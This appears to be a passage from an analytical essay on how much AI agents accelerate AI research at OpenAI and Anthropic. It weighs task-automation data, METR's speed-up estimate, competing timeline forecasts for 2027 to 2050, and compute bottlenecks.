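The formula treats the mix of work as fixed, but faster engineering can change it. A team that can test 100 mediocre ideas overnight has less need to think hard about one, which is why evolutionary search can work with a model that is usually wrong. But if coding and other work can't replace each other at all, even the amount of useful code people can write is limited, as Thomas Kwa of METR points out in a post about Anthropic's researchers. If the other work used to take half their time, they can at most double their output of useful code. A company that reports a much larger increase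 in code has therefore either reduced the time the other work takes or written a lot of code it didn't need.

### Which parts of AI research need new designs?

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks. (O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.) The tasks fall into six phases, which differ a good deal in how much they depend on new ideas:

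| Phase | What it covers | Need for new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Mostly judgement |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | High |
| Build | Code and datasets | Usually low |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Very low |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | Judgement, and sometimes a new idea from an odd result |
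| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Very low |

Epoch AI's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task. A rating of 0 means that AI adds nothing, 2 that it assists, 4 that it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, and 5 that it needs little or no human involvement. They call the ratings subjective. They separate out tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree most about those.

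The *p* in Amdahl's law is the share of working time that can be automated, not the share of tasks. If agents could do 54 of 60 tasks, they would cover 90% of the list, but the other six might take half of everyone's time. Some tasks may also disappear instead of being automated. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that summarises results for colleagues, which agents might not need.

### Could scale and small improvements be enough?

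AI research might speed up without much invention. Companies can train larger models with roughly the same design, while agents tune the settings, fix bugs and speed up the code. Karpathy's agent cut training time by 11% with about 20 modest edits, and six rounds of savings that size would halve it. This kind of work could also produce models that are better at inventing. Research that people still directed has already done so once, producing the models that found the 3-SAT and 3SUM algorithms.

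The nanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of how much new methods contribute compared with borrowed and adapted ones. By METR's figures, methods invented in the contest account for only a 1.6-fold speedup. Without them, training would still have become 20 times as fast, instead of 32 times.

However, agents in a contest can borrow methods that researchers across the field invented, and the field would lose its source of new methods if agents replaced those researchers. The literature may contain enough unused ideas to last for years, but nobody knows how many there are. The apple-picking model suggests that agents might also use up the easy improvements quickly. Increases in scale are limited too, because they require new data centres, which better software doesn't build.

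AI systems' lack of deep invention is a weak reason to expect little acceleration in AI research over the next year or two, but a much better reason to doubt that the acceleration would continue without people.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of the company's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from better choices of task.

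*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Checking a run requires no new design. The inference result is more surprising, because such code is fairly easy to test and searches have done well on small pieces of it, such as GPU kernels. The difficulty may be in fitting a change into a large system, which the searches mostly avoided. Whatever the reason, agents still need to master ordinary engineering as well as invention.

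An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

The most direct evidence about new ideas comes from interviews with OpenAI's researchers. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Cunningham and Shetty expected agents to find the least in pretraining, so Codex's reported contribution there counts against a simple version of their model. But "helped generate" could mean anything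 from proposing a new method to running the experiment that prompted one, and the interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index behind these figures weights each task by the human time it takes and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" corresponds roughly to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervises. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

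### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is 1.9 times as fast as it was earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A few METR researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

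If Amdahl's law applies, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 41% of the work, since 1/(1 − 0.41) is about 1.7. Claude led only 26% of the work in August. Both figures could be right, because Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, and the share it leads may have grown by October.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.1, AI would need to speed up only 9% of the work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

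Even a correct estimate of 1.9 would provide little evidence about invention. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and a company can improve its scores on such tasks with better data, more reinforcement learning and faster code. The estimate would show that scaling and small improvements are working, at least for now.

### Forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2050

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published much earlier dates than before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names the report as the biggest single reason for the change. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the group has moved its dates slightly too far. OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research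 Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a broader milestone in April and May.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
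| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027: below 50%, but not far below |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century |

The AI Futures dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

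### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues extend several trends until they reach the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- AI's "research taste", meaning roughly its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028.
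- The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

Lifland and colleagues account for invention through research taste, which they treat as a quantity that rises steadily as AI models improve, like a benchmark score. In the middle run of their restricted model, AI has the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

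That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which agents judged their ideas on too little evidence. InnovationEval's agents did no better at producing a method like the hidden one. Those agents mostly used models from before September, and two projects and one hidden method are a small sample. Still, these are the closest existing tests of taste, and none suggests that agents had reached the human median.

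Taste may matter less than it seems, because the AI Futures Project defines its milestone by comparing two whole workforces. Thousands of fast agents with mediocre ideas could beat a small team of brilliant people working without AI, provided the agents had enough computing power to test all their ideas. Automating software engineering would need even less invention. The group calls that earlier milestone the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers.

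Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to forecast the Automated Coder by extrapolating the speed-up that engineers get from AI, minus one. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be twice as productive as they would be without AI after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months. This calculation does not depend on whether the code contains new designs.

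The group's dates have moved a lot. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. The group's dates changed little in August. METR then estimated an acceleration so large that even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

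A surprise of that size is a good reason both to revise a model and to suspect the measurement. Repeating METR's study at another company could move these dates much earlier or later. A series of shadow evaluations could do the same if the original authors accepted the agents' papers, or kept rejecting papers from the newest models.

Mowshowitz relies on much the same evidence and makes no separate assumption about invention. He stresses that past observations are noisy and that small differences in the rate of exponential growth can change the dates dramatically. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slowed development.

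### OpenAI's target

In September 2026, OpenAI reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. A month later, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

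An intern in this sense doesn't need to invent anything. It is less clear whether the automated researcher planned for March 2028 would need to, because it would still work under human supervision. If people keep choosing the directions, OpenAI could reach the target with agents that mainly carry out and refine human ideas, but if supervision only means approving plans, the agents would need ideas of their own. The share of high-level planning in the agents' output and the source of the main ideas in OpenAI's next few models would help show which case the company is approaching.

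OpenAI's report includes a survey of 101 people that offers another way to track progress. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This question differs from the one in the AI Futures definition, but a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would presumably answer 100%.

### Why a panel says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI would also have to match excellent lawyers, managers and historians, whose work is seldom scored. If AI invents only where results are easy to check, reaching this milestone should take much longer than automating AI research. The poll also predates both the results on 3SUM and 3-SAT and METR's report.

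But the wider milestone can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to quickly extend AI's abilities from one field to all the others, while the panel's median members evidently don't. Success on open-ended projects in fields unlike programming would be the best reason for the panel to move its dates earlier.

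### The sceptical case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Kapoor also worked on the shadow evaluations, and that team expects agents to speed up narrow work but not to start broad, self-sustaining progress. On this view, people remain necessary because parts of research are hard to automate and because automation creates new work for them.

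*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes two diagrams adapted from Kapoor. One shows Amdahl's law, with people still doing the parts that agents can't. The other shows an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of human work. If agents cut the 100-day project to 10.9 days but people then need ten more days to check the agents' work, research goes 4.8 times as fast instead of nine times.

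Some new work of this kind has appeared. OpenAI released its mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. But agents also remove work. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Sceptics would have to change their minds if agents regularly produced the ideas behind new models and the human share of the work kept shrinking. Rising success rates on delegated tasks would be weaker evidence against their view if people still supplied nearly all the directions.

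### Why more data may not settle it

Other workshop participants expected each improvement in AI to speed up the next, and research eventually to go 10, 100 or 1,000 times as fast. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. If the first adds 20% to the pace and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 40%. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a fizzle. If each improvement adds more than the last, the result is an explosion.

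An explosion in AI progress and a stall can look alike in their early stages, and each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When agents take over more tasks, people who expect an explosion say this will help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that the automated tasks were easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings agents closer to the next obstacle. Both camps can explain away evidence about verifiability in the same way.

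Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. MLS-Bench and InnovationEval now test ideas, and shadow evaluations test some of the strategy, so forecasters have evidence that Toner and colleagues lacked. They also suggest tracking the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Of the indicators proposed so far, this comes closest to measuring invention, but a company would have to publish how it assigned the credit.

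### Compute and slow experiments

Even agents that invent as well as the best people would need computing power to test their ideas. InnovationEval gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours for one project. At that rate, a thousand agents would use three million GPU-hours before testing any method at full scale. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of others. If a large training run takes three months and each design depends on the one before, a company can complete only four rounds a year, however fast its agents think.

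Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more impressive than making staff 1.7 times as productive, partly because progress also depends on compute. Suppose that half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that agents can't shorten. To make the whole project 1.7 times as fast, agents would have to speed up the other half by a factor of 5.7. However inventive they were, they couldn't make the project more than twice as fast unless testing also sped up.

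Scarce compute also makes judgement more valuable. If a company has enough compute for 50 serious tests a year and 2% of plausible ideas work, it will find about one good idea a year, whether its agents suggest 500 or 50,000. If better judgement raised the success rate of tested ideas to 10%, it would find five. Agents generate ideas easily, but they have a poor record of deciding which ones deserve a serious test.

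Researchers can get more out of limited compute by testing ideas on small models first, although some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. More efficient training methods, such as Muon, also free compute for more experiments, though developing them takes compute too.

OpenAI's security restrictions unintentionally showed how scarce compute is. In August 2026, new rules cut the GPUs used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed GPUs, which offset about 85% of the drop, as one would expect if experiments had been waiting for compute.

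METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration there over the next year. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.
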